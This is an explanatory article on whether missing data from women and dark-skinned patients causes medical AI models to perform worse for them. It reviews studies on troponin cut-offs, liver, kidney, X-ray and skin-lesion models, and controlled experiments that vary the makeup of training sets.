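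In *Women in Prescription Drug Testing* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, found that for more than 60% of the drugs it surveyed, women made up a smaller share of trial participants than of people with the disease. But for most of the drugs, the trials included enough women to detect a difference in how the sexes responded. For example, a trial with 1,000 women among its 3,000 participants under-represents women if they are half the patients, but 1,000 women could still be enough to detect a difference.

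Including enough women in a trial is of little use unless someone compares their results with the men's, and Kessler acknowledged that companies did not routinely do so. The FDA's first rule on analysing subgroups, in 1985, covered children, older people and patients with kidney failure but omitted sex and race, according to the agency's timeline. In the early 1990s, companies therefore probably had data that could have filled some of the gaps in medical knowledge about women, but had not analysed it.

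In more recent counts, the skew is largest in the earliest trials. *Gender differences in clinical registration trials* (Labots, Jones and colleagues, 2018) examined the FDA files of 38 widely prescribed drugs. Women made up 22% of participants in phase 1, 48% in phase 2 and 49% in phase 3. The claim that the exclusion of women is overstated holds for the later trials in this sample, but it is weaker for phase 1, which companies use to learn how the body handles a drug and which doses are safe.

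Women can make up about half of participants overall and still be under-represented in particular fields. *Enrollment of female participants in United States drug and device phase 1–3 clinical trials between 2016 and 2019* (Sosinsky, Rich-Edwards and colleagues, 2022) compared women's share of participants with their share of patients.

| Field | Women among trial participants | Women among patients |
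|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 42% | 49% |
| Cancer | 41% | 51% |
| Psychiatry | 42% | 60% |

These figures are weak evidence about the records most medical models train on, because those usually come from hospitals rather than drug trials. At the University of Michigan's hospital, for example, women account for half of admissions. Trials and other reference studies can still affect a model trained on hospital records, because they influence what doctors prescribe and whom they diagnose.

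### One troponin cut-off or two

A male norm can enter a diagnosis through the blood test for heart attacks. The test measures troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Doctors treat a level as abnormal if it is above the 99th percentile for healthy people, and they combine this result with symptoms and other tests to diagnose a heart attack.

Healthy women tend to have less troponin in their blood than healthy men. For one widely used high-sensitivity test, the 99th percentile is 16 nanograms per litre for women, 34 for men and 26 for both sexes combined. A level of 20 in a woman is therefore normal by the shared cut-off but abnormal by the cut-off for women.

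Even if the reference group includes as many women as men, the shared cut-off is still much closer to the male norm, because it depends on the highest 1% of readings and most of those come from men. If hardly any healthy women have a level above 26, about 2% of healthy men and almost no healthy women will exceed the cut-off from a group that is half women.

*High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah et al., 2015) studied 1,126 patients with a suspected heart attack. The hospital's existing test used a cut-off of 50 ng/L for everybody. With the high-sensitivity test and separate cut-offs for women and men, the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack rose from 11% to 22%, and the share of men rose from 19% to 21%.

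The additional women were seriously ill. Of those with levels from 17 to 49, which their doctors had not seen, 25% died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 24% of women above the old cut-off and 4% of women at or below 16.

*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee et al., 2019) reports a larger trial of whether the change helped patients, which followed 48,282 people as ten Scottish hospitals introduced the new test and cut-offs. The number of women identified with heart muscle damage, which can have causes other than a heart attack, rose by 42%, compared with 6% for men. But among women with damage, the share who had a later heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year only fell from 18% to 17%.

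One possible reason is that doctors treated the newly identified women differently from men. After the change, 15% of women with heart muscle damage had a procedure to reopen or bypass blocked arteries, compared with 34% of men, and women also received fewer preventive drugs. Some of this difference may have been appropriate, since heart muscle damage not caused by a blocked artery needs different treatment. The hospitals also changed the test and the cut-offs together, so the trial cannot show the effect of separate cut-offs alone.

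Both studies examined doctors' diagnoses, not models. But a model trained on diagnoses made with the shared cut-off will inherit the resulting errors through its labels. Relabelling old records with separate cut-offs could correct some of these errors if the hospital stored the troponin levels.

### Missed liver disease

The Indian Liver Patient Dataset is a public collection of 583 patient records, 441 from men and 142 (24%) from women. Researchers often use it to build models that diagnose liver disease from blood tests. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, found that earlier papers reported accuracies above 70% but had not compared results for men and women.

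They rebuilt four common types of model and trained each one 100 times on different random splits of the data. All four missed a larger share of sick women than of sick men. They then added artificial patients, made by blending the records of similar real ones, until the data had 595 patients of each sex. The table shows how many percentage points higher the false negative rate was for women.

| Model | Original mix of sexes | Equal numbers |
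|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |

Balancing narrowed the gap for the random forest and reversed the small gap for the support vector machine. It made almost no difference to naive Bayes and widened the gap for logistic regression. If the shortage of women had been the main cause, adding more women should have helped more consistently.

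The balancing may explain some of these results, because it equalised the number of men and women but not the proportion of each who were ill. In the original data, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. In the balanced set, 31% of the women (187 of 595) and 54% of the men (324 of 595) had it. The models had sex as an input, so they could learn from this set that women were usually healthy. When Straw and Wu had a program choose the most useful inputs for the random forest, sex became one of the top two after balancing.

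All four models also wrongly flagged fewer healthy women than healthy men, by 7 to 18 percentage points. As in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' chest X-ray study, this suggests that the models were less likely to diagnose women, whether or not they were ill. A lower threshold for women could correct only part of the problem, because three of the four models also had a lower AUC for women, by 3 to 7 points.

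Straw and Wu suggest that the blood tests themselves may be less informative for women. The markers varied less among women than among men. Two liver enzymes were more closely related to disease in women, while albumin, a protein made by the liver, was more closely related to it in men. The dataset also includes only 92 women with liver disease, so a 30% test set contains about 28 of them, and repeating the split 100 times reuses the same women.

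The male majority and the gap in missed cases therefore occurred together, but the study does not show that the majority caused the gap. An experiment could test this by varying the share of women in the training data while keeping the rate of disease in each sex fixed, as researchers have done with chest X-rays.

*Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* provides stronger evidence that the make-up of a training set can matter. It describes a model that predicts liver cancer in people with fatty liver disease, which worked best when trained on both sexes. When trained only on men, it had an AUC of 0.93 for men and 0.83 for women. In a different set-up, a version trained only on women had an AUC of 0.84 for women and 0.77 for men.

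Each version of the model did worse on the sex left out of its training data. If women's cancers were just harder to predict, the model trained on women should have done better on men, so leaving out one sex probably caused much of the drop. Because the experiment left one sex out completely, it does not show how much harm a dataset with 24% women would do.

Additional records from women may also lack the information a model needs. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, a 2026 study of fatty liver disease, found that training separate models for each sex improved predictions for men, but that predictions for women remained poor. The paper recommends adding women's reproductive history and hormonal changes, which datasets have usually left out. In Chen and colleagues' terms, error caused by these missing variables would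 count as noise.

### Kidney injury in veterans

In 2019 the AI company DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs presented a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients at veterans' hospitals. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* quotes the developers' warning that women made up 6.38% of patients and that the model performed worse for them. The model detected 56% of men's episodes of kidney injury and 45% of women's.

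The dataset accurately represented patients at the veterans' hospitals, nearly all of whom were men, but poorly represented those at an ordinary hospital.

Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan rebuilt DeepMind's model in 2022 to test it elsewhere. The university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that they used 278,813 hospital stays from 118 veterans' hospitals, where 94% of patients were men, and 165,359 from the university's own hospital. Their version was only an approximation because DeepMind had not released its model and the veterans' computing system lacked the hardware to train a similar neural network efficiently. They instead used 160 rounds of decision trees, with each round correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and fewer than half as many inputs as DeepMind.

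The gap was largest for severe kidney injury. In the table, "severe" means roughly that creatinine, a waste product the kidneys normally remove from the blood, rose to at least three times the patient's usual level. The extended model is the original model plus ten rounds of trees trained on Michigan patients, half of them women.

| Model | Tested on | AUC for women | AUC for men |
|---|---|---|---|
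| Trained on veterans | Veterans | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on veterans | Michigan patients | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Extended | Michigan patients | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Extended | Veterans | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The result depended on the severity of the injury. For kidney injury of any severity, the original model, trained on 94% men, did slightly worse for women than for men among veterans (AUC 0.79 compared with 0.82) but equally well for both sexes at Michigan (about 0.85 for women and 0.84 for men).

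The extra training halved the gap for severe injury at Michigan, but the result doesn't show how much of that improvement came from adding data from women. The new data also came from the hospital where the researchers then tested the model, and accuracy rose for men too. To isolate the effect of sex, the researchers would have had to compare this model with one trained further on data from the same number of Michigan men.

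The gap remained among veterans, and Cao and colleagues concluded that a small number of women could not fully explain it. They then selected Michigan women who resembled the women veterans in age, race, and rates of chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The extended model worked about as well for these women as for other Michigan women, so those characteristics did not explain the gap either. The researchers think veterans' hospitals may treat women differently from men in ways that affect the records, but they did not measure this.

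The evidence against a shortage of data is weaker than it looks. Adding women from Michigan did not increase the number of women veterans, and if the two hospital systems record or treat kidney injury differently, the Michigan women may be a poor substitute. Only 94 women in the whole veterans' dataset developed severe kidney injury in hospital, compared with 2,150 men, so more records from women veterans might still have helped.

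The reported worsening among veterans is also too small to rely on. The gap grew from 13 to 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals for women before and after the extra training largely overlap (0.65 to 0.77 and 0.63 to 0.75). About a fifth of the women veterans were in the test set, so these figures are probably based on around 20 women with severe injury. The researchers mention the small number of cases as a possible source of error.

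The gap occurred alongside the male share of the data in both hospital systems, but this study could not determine whether that share caused it. The veterans' department had not put the DeepMind model into widespread use when the replication was published.

### Better results for women

Training on equal numbers of men and women does not guarantee equal results, and models do not always perform worse for women. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained a model on brain scans from a study population of 432 people. They had matched the numbers of men and women within each age band, separately for healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, so the rate of disease was the same for both sexes, unlike in the balanced liver data.

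The model detected 84% of women with Alzheimer's and 71% of men. It correctly cleared 91% of healthy women and 87% of healthy men. Unlike the liver models, it was better for women on both measures, so moving the threshold would not close the gap. The AUC was 0.95 for women and 0.86 for men.

The women with Alzheimer's were not clearly more ill than the men, since two of three clinical scores did not differ significantly and the third showed only a weak difference in some versions of the data. The brain regions the model relied on varied more among men, which suggests the disease may be harder to recognise in men's scans. Each test set contained only 18 people with Alzheimer's, but the researchers repeated the experiment with ten different selections of patients. If the original dataset had been mostly female, readers could easily have attributed the men's results to its make-up.

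### What the makers of approved devices report

Hospitals usually cannot check whether a product has such a gap before they buy it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for 903 devices. The documents described a clinical performance study for 505 of them, and only 145 of those (29%) had data by sex. Manufacturers may have had figures for the others that were not in these documents.

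## Does adding women's data improve diagnosis for women?

In the liver and kidney studies, most of the patients were men and most of the models did worse for women, but neither study could show that the shortage of women caused the worse results. Researchers can test whether it does with a controlled experiment. They train the same kind of model several times, vary the share of women in the training set, and test each version on men and women separately. They keep the training set the same size, so every added woman replaces a man. Otherwise, adding women would also give the model more data, and nobody could tell which change had helped.

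An experiment that varies the share of women in the training data measures how much women's results improve as that share rises, and how large a gap between women and men remains when the shares are equal. A model can keep improving for women as their data is added and still do worse for them than for men. People who blame missing data expect a clear improvement and little remaining gap, while those who blame labels and measurements expect much of the gap to remain even when the shares are equal.

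### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained a network to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays from a public NIH collection. Women's X-rays made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so a difference in disease rates could not explain the results. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

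Models trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Two other types of network showed the same pattern, as did a second X-ray collection, CheXpert. Even when a sex supplied a quarter of the images, its average AUC across the diseases was significantly lower than with balanced data.

Models trained on balanced data diagnosed each sex about as well as models trained on that sex alone. The balanced set had half as many images of women as the all-female set, so the images of men apparently made up for the missing ones. Rolf and colleagues' formula includes a term for this benefit that a group gets from everyone's data. For a developer with a mostly male dataset, the result suggests that moving towards balance is worthwhile, but that making the dataset mostly female would gain little more.

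In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found similar results for photographs of skin lesions. They varied the sex ratio in training sets drawn from 35,884 images in the ISIC archive, with one image per patient. Models trained mostly on men were better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones in men. Unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, Raumanns and colleagues got the best results for each sex by training on that sex alone.

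Raumanns and colleagues conclude that sex gaps arise mainly from imbalance in the data, but their results suggest that imbalance was not the only cause. They tried two training methods designed to reduce bias, one that makes the model predict the patient's sex as a second task and one that discourages it from encoding sex. These methods narrowed or removed gaps even in both balanced and mostly female training sets, where a shortage of women could not have caused them.

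Adding women's data can make only a small difference. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* tested models that score how far a person's brain anatomy departs from the norm. Errors rose slightly when one sex outnumbered the other by four to one in the training set, and rose more at ten to one. Errors tended to be lower for the over-represented sex.

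### Do breasts explain the gap in X-rays?

Some models do worse for women even when all their training images come from women. One proposed reason is that the shadow of a breast can hide an abnormality in the lower lung, which makes women's X-rays harder to read even for radiologists (*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, 2024).

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether anatomy explains why models perform differently for men and women. They used the same two X-ray collections as Larrazabal and colleagues, with one image per patient, and trained models on 0%, 50% or 100% women. In detecting collapsed lungs, models did better for men on the NIH images and better for women on the CheXpert images, whatever the share of women in the training data. Women's anatomy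 does not change between hospitals, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of both results.

The researchers also cut off the lower two fifths of every X-ray, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap between them remained. The test is imprecise because the cut also removed part of the lungs.

In another test, the researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs on equal numbers of men and women from one collection and tested it on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection had supplied the training data. The gaps therefore probably come from something about those images or their labels, and adding women to the training set would be unlikely to remove them.

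Weng and colleagues could not identify the cause. Chest drains are one possible cause. In both collections, according to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. If one hospital's records contain more women in these two groups, its data will show a gap that another hospital's do not.

Large gaps in AUC between the sexes also seem less common than the attention to them suggests. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested chest X-ray models built on nine publicly available image networks. They found a significant difference in AUC between men and women in only one of five X-ray collections. They did not vary the share of women, so their results cannot show what balancing would do. However, most of these collections had little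 gap in AUC for balancing to close.

### When men's scans work better for women

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found a case in which training on men's scans worked better for women than training on women's scans. They trained models to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, a task called segmentation, which is a step towards measuring an organ, not a diagnosis. They trained each model on men only or women only, with training sets of equal size.

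In the AMOS collection, the model trained on men outlined women's left kidneys better than the model trained on women. Its overlap with the correct outline was 1.25% higher, and its distance from the correct outline at the worst points was only about a quarter as large. In the TotalSegmentator collection, training on women instead of men reduced the overlap for men's kidneys by about 6%.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that a model's performance depends on how much the organs in its training set vary. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres for men and 69 for women. A model trained on a wide range of kidneys may perform better on any new one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across a few training sets, and the researchers did not test it by choosing training sets for their variety.

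The evidence from COVID-19 is weaker. In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) trained models to recognise the disease using sets of X-rays with 11 different sex ratios, from all female to all male. Each experiment used 1,400 images and was repeated five times. Average accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%, and the researchers concluded that sex had no clear influence.

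The experiment could easily have missed an effect of the sex ratio. The researchers reported accuracy for all patients together, so a loss for women could have cancelled out a gain for men. They also varied the sex ratio only among COVID-19 patients and kept the comparison group half female. The COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and the others from the NIH collection, so a model could score well by recognising where an image came from, whatever the patient's sex.

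### When one sex is harder to diagnose

The Alzheimer's model that did better for women was trained on equal numbers of men and women, so its results don't show how a different balance would have affected its performance. Klingenberg and colleagues wanted to train models on one sex at a time, but when they halved the training set to make a fair comparison, accuracy fell so far that they abandoned the plan. One of their explanations for the gap between the sexes is that men's brains may withstand more of the disease before symptoms appear, so some of the men labelled healthy may have had scans that looked like those of patients.

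If one sex is harder to diagnose, equal numbers of women and men in the training data may not be the best mix. *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) studied this possibility, calling a group "harder" if a model trained on balanced data does worse for it. Its authors include Enzo Ferrante and Diego Milone, two of Larrazabal's co-authors.

They first simulated healthy and sick men and women, then flipped the "healthy" or "sick" label for a random share of the women, from none to half. With no flipped labels, training on equal numbers of men and women gave the best results. As more labels were flipped, the best training set contained more women. In this simulation, the mix with the smallest gap between men and women also had the highest overall accuracy.

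More examples help here because the errors are random. If 40% of the labels are wrong, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones, so a model with enough examples can learn the right answer. Extra records would not correct a consistent error, such as a diagnostic cut-off that is too high for women.

Claucich and colleagues then turned to real images, again with one X-ray per patient. The best training mix for detecting cloudy areas in the lungs in CheXpert images was 60% women. However, the gap was already small with equal numbers of women and men, and the best of 11 mixes will usually look slightly better than an equal mix by chance alone. The result was clearer in a non-medical test, where the task was to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Men were harder to classify, and training on 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 percentage points while slightly raising overall accuracy.

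Balancing training data by sex can improve diagnosis of one heart condition and worsen it for another. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compared balanced and unbalanced training on two sets of patient records. For coronary artery disease, balancing reduced the share of sick women whom the models missed from 25% to 5%, without worsening results for men. For heart failure, it lowered overall accuracy from 84% to 76%, and accuracy for men fell even further. The paper suggests that some signs may be linked to a higher chance of disease in one sex and a lower chance in the other, which would make it harder for a model to learn from both. Both datasets were small, and the study did not keep the size of the training set fixed.

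### How differently the model represents men and women

Alloula and colleagues looked for a general rule to predict when a group's share of the training data matters. They used four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. For each, they trained a base model on a random sample and then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on a second set of examples. They made 11 versions of this second set, all the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

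They summarised each result as a slope, the change in a group's accuracy as its share of the training data goes from 0 to 100%. The slopes on the three real datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14, so accuracy rose by up to 14 percentage points for some groups and did not change for others. The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each row. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on sick patients and the accuracy on healthy patients.

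| Task | Groups | Whole model fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Men and women | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Front and side views | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Portable and fixed scanners | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Skin cancer | Men and women | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin cancer | Source of the photographs | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin cancer | Two random groups | −1.0 | −0.1 |

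The share of women in the training data hardly affected X-ray diagnosis but did affect skin cancer diagnosis, in line with Raumanns and colleagues' results. The random groups should have a true slope of zero, so their measured slopes show roughly how large the noise is. A slope of about one point in the skin data is therefore little evidence of an effect.

Three common explanations did not reliably predict the slopes: that groups gain more from a larger share when they are rare in the base model's training data, when the base model does badly on them, or when their rate of disease is unusual. The last two did fit the online comments well.

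Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last layer uses that list to predict whether the patient has the disease. If sick women's lists resemble sick men's, and healthy women's resemble healthy men's, the last layer can learn the same rule from either sex, but if the lists differ by sex, it needs examples from both.

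In the digit example, the model had to tell odd numbers from even ones. Colour made little difference to its representations, and a model fine-tuned only on red digits did well on green ones. Digits below and above five had more distinct representations, and accuracy on either group fell sharply when that group was missing from the fine-tuning data.

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of the hypothesis. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap. Let ε be a number at least as large as the distance between men's and women's representations, both among the sick and among the healthy. For two models fine-tuned on different shares of women,

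|A₁(g) − A₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|

where A₁(g) and A₂(g) are the models' accuracies for one sex, and A₁ and A₂ are their accuracies for everyone.

The proof uses the set of representations for which each model outputs "yes". Among sick people, the probability that a woman's representation is in that set is within ε of the probability for everyone, and the same holds among healthy people. Each model's accuracy for women is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so two models' accuracies for women can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.02 and the two models are right 80% and 81% of the time overall, their accuracies for women can differ by at most five percentage points.

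The theorem assumes that the base model's representations stay fixed, that the two fine-tuning sets differ only in their mix of groups, and that both models are tested on the same population. It gives only an upper limit on the effect of the share, so a small ε guarantees a small effect, but the effect can also be small when ε is large.

In practice the limit is often far above the effects in the table. Most of the calculated limits were between 0 and 25 points. For the skin lesions, even random groups gave limits above 50 points, because the test set was too small to measure the distance well. Alloula and colleagues also measured the distance for each number in the list separately and took the average. A low average doesn't guarantee that two groups are alike, because they can match on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine.

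The experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. Groups with more distinct representations tended to gain more from a larger share of the training data, even when the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch. They also trained a chest X-ray model to make the groups' representations more similar. The average slope fell from one percentage point to zero, as the hypothesis predicts, but overall accuracy fell from 79% to 74%. A less accurate model may respond less to its training data for other reasons, so this test supports the hypothesis but does not prove it.

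### Can the results be reconciled?

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the effect of women's share of the training data is considered separately from the gap between the sexes that remains when the data are balanced. Larrazabal and colleagues showed that the share affects results. Weng and colleagues agree, and found a strong effect for some diseases, but they disagree that the share explains the whole gap.

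Pre-training accounts for another part of the difference. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs, so the training of their men-only models included no X-rays of women. Alloula and colleagues started from a model already trained on about 33,000 chest X-rays of both sexes, so their "0% women" describes only the final stage of training. A small slope at that stage does not mean that a model could do without women's data. When they trained models from scratch, the effects on loss were about ten times as large as when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

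Some of the difference between skin lesions and X-rays may also come from the amount of data. The skin lesion models had about 3,200 images for fine-tuning and the X-ray models had about 22,000. In the X-ray data, a group's share mattered slightly more when the fine-tuning set was smaller.

Repeated images are a more serious concern. The NIH collection has fewer than four images per patient on average, but one patient has 184. If images of the same woman appear in both the training and test sets, a model can do well by recognising her. This can happen only when the training set includes women, so the result would look like an effect of sex. Larrazabal and colleagues describe their splits in terms of images and do not state that they kept each patient's images together. But Weng and colleagues used one image per patient and still found that women's share of the training data mattered for some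 diseases, so repeated images cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the gap that remains after balancing could come from wrong labels, such as those produced when software misreads follow-up reports. When Weng and colleagues stopped choosing each patient's image at random and instead chose one labelled with a disease if the patient had one, results improved considerably, especially on the NIH data. They take this as a sign that many "no finding" labels are wrong. If such errors are more common for one sex, even a perfect model will show a gap in the test results.

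The imaging results fairly consistently suggest that having few or no women in the data can make a model worse for women, mainly when it was not trained on women's images at an earlier stage and the image features it uses to detect the disease differ between the sexes. The benefit of raising women's share of the data often shrinks well before they are a majority. Nobody has yet explained why the gap for collapsed lungs favours men in one hospital's X-rays and women in another's.

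### What to check before paying for more data

A developer whose model does worse for women should first check whether its AUC is lower for them or only its error rates at the chosen threshold are higher. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining, since changing it takes almost no effort. More data is more likely to help when the AUC itself is lower.

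The gap also has to be larger than chance would explain. Several images of one patient are not independent evidence, so a test that counts them separately will find "significant" differences too often. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this by resampling patients and keeping each patient's images together. Even then, the number of sick women in the data limits what a test can show.

New records from the same source would repeat any consistent mistakes in the labels, so a doctor could recheck a sample of women's and men's labels against later scans or other reliable evidence.

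The developer can then repeat the controlled experiment on the data already available, training on sets of the same size with different shares of women. More women's records will probably help if women's results are still improving at the largest share, but probably won't if the results have levelled off. Repeating the test with two random groups of patients in place of women and men shows how much of the change is noise. Buying data would add records instead of replacing them, so it also helps to compare the effect of adding some women with that of adding the same number of men.

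Measuring how far apart a model's representations of men and women are takes less computation, because it requires no retraining. Alloula and colleagues tried this on two large models that other researchers had trained on more than a million images each. The models' representations differed more between front and side X-ray views, and between scanning procedures, than between men and women, so the researchers predicted that balancing the views or procedures would help more than balancing the sexes. When they fine-tuned the models on chest X-rays, balancing by view or procedure raised average accuracy for the groups by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex made little difference.

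## What happens when skin tones, ancestries and dialects are missing?

In chest X-rays, the share of women in the training data often made little difference, probably because the models already represented men and women in similar ways. Skin tone, dialect and ancestry could matter more. Skin tone affects the colours in a photograph, dialect affects the sounds in a recording, and ancestry affects which genetic variants people tend to inherit together.

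### Skin cancer on dark skin

Most public collections of skin images show mainly fair skin or do not record skin type, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*. Only 2.1% of the images had a skin-type label, so nobody knows exactly how many show dark skin. The doctors who label such images learned from similarly skewed material. *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* cites an analysis that found dark skin in 4% to 18% of the pictures in dermatology textbooks.

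*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, the first public benchmark with biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. It has 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied. Of these, 208 show light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II), 207 show dark skin (types V and VI) and the rest show skin in between. The researchers matched patients in the light and dark groups by age and sex, and the groups contain 49 and 48 cancers respectively.

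The researchers tested three models that distinguish malignant from benign lesions. ModelDerm was trained on data from white and Asian patients, and the other two mostly on data from white patients. Three dermatologists also judged photographs of the lesions, without seeing the patients or the biopsy results. The table gives the AUCs.

| | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
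|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, but even on light skin they did far worse than in their original tests, so most of the drop must have causes other than skin tone. The photographs came mainly from smartphones, whereas HAM 10000 was trained only on close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument. The benign lesions were also unusually hard to judge, since a doctor had found each one suspicious enough to biopsy.

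At the thresholds chosen in the original tests, ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. DeepDerm wrongly flagged 62% of benign lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin, so it tended to give lesions on dark skin lower scores, whether or not they were cancer. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers on dark skin, but DeepDerm's AUC there was 0.50, no better than chance.

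### Rare cancers and doctors' labels

Common types made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin, so some of the gap could reflect rare diseases. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, but DeepDerm and HAM 10000 still did worse on dark skin. These results are uncertain because only 16 cancers remained in the dark-skinned group.

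The dermatologists' results show how much the mix of diseases can matter. By majority vote, they recognised 84% of cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives 72% and 59%, but its significance test fits the table.) The published rates imply that they found 39 of 42 common cancers on light skin and 10 of 16 on dark skin. They found uncommon cancers at about the same rate on both, with 2 of 7 on light skin and 9 of 32 on dark skin. If common types had made up the same share of cancers on dark skin as on light skin, the dermatologists would have found about 58% of the cancers on dark skin, and the gap would have been 26 percentage points instead of 44.

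Many developers use dermatologists' judgements of photographs as labels, so their models can learn to miss the same cancers the dermatologists missed. Labels based on biopsies avoid this problem.

### Closing the gap with about 400 photographs

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the new collection, or about 390 photographs, and tested them on another 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The gap between light and dark skin had closed, and both models did better on dark skin than the dermatologists had.

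This is good evidence that suitable data can remove a gap, but skin tone may not have been the only useful thing in the data, because fine-tuning also gave the models biopsy-based labels, smartphone photographs and examples of rare cancers. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare the result with fine-tuning on photographs of the same number of light-skinned patients from the same clinics. The test photographs also came from those clinics, so the models might do worse elsewhere.

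The researchers also tried three training methods meant to make DeepDerm work equally well across groups without adding data. None narrowed the gap. But they grouped the images by source rather than by skin tone, so the experiment was a weak test of what such methods can do.

Low contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin may be another cause. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) found a clear skin-tone gap in the low-contrast photographs from the same collection and almost none in the high-contrast ones. Fine-tuning reduced this effect too. If some lesions are harder to see, equal numbers of images may not be enough. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, a model trained on skin types 4 and 5 did worse than one trained on the same number of images of types 1 to 3. The study was small, but its result is consistent with Claucich and colleagues'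 finding that a harder group may need more than half the data.

### Are unfamiliar diseases a bigger problem?

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues argue in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) that the field has blamed skin tone for failures that come mainly from diseases unfamiliar to the models. Image collections such as HAM 10000 contain mostly cancers and similar growths, while many patients have eczema or infections. The researchers trained one model on cancer images and took three existing models from other developers. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each of the four models, leaving the models' representations unchanged.

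The model trained on cancer images had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across categories) of 62% on familiar types of lesion, but only 21% on a collection of mainly other skin conditions. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups in Diverse Dermatology Images ranged from 10 to 18 percentage points across the four models. One model did worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest.

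These figures are hard to compare directly. The skin-tone test had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, while the test on unfamiliar diseases had seven, so guessing would score about 14%. A gap of 14 points is therefore more serious on the first test than on the second. However, each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst results.

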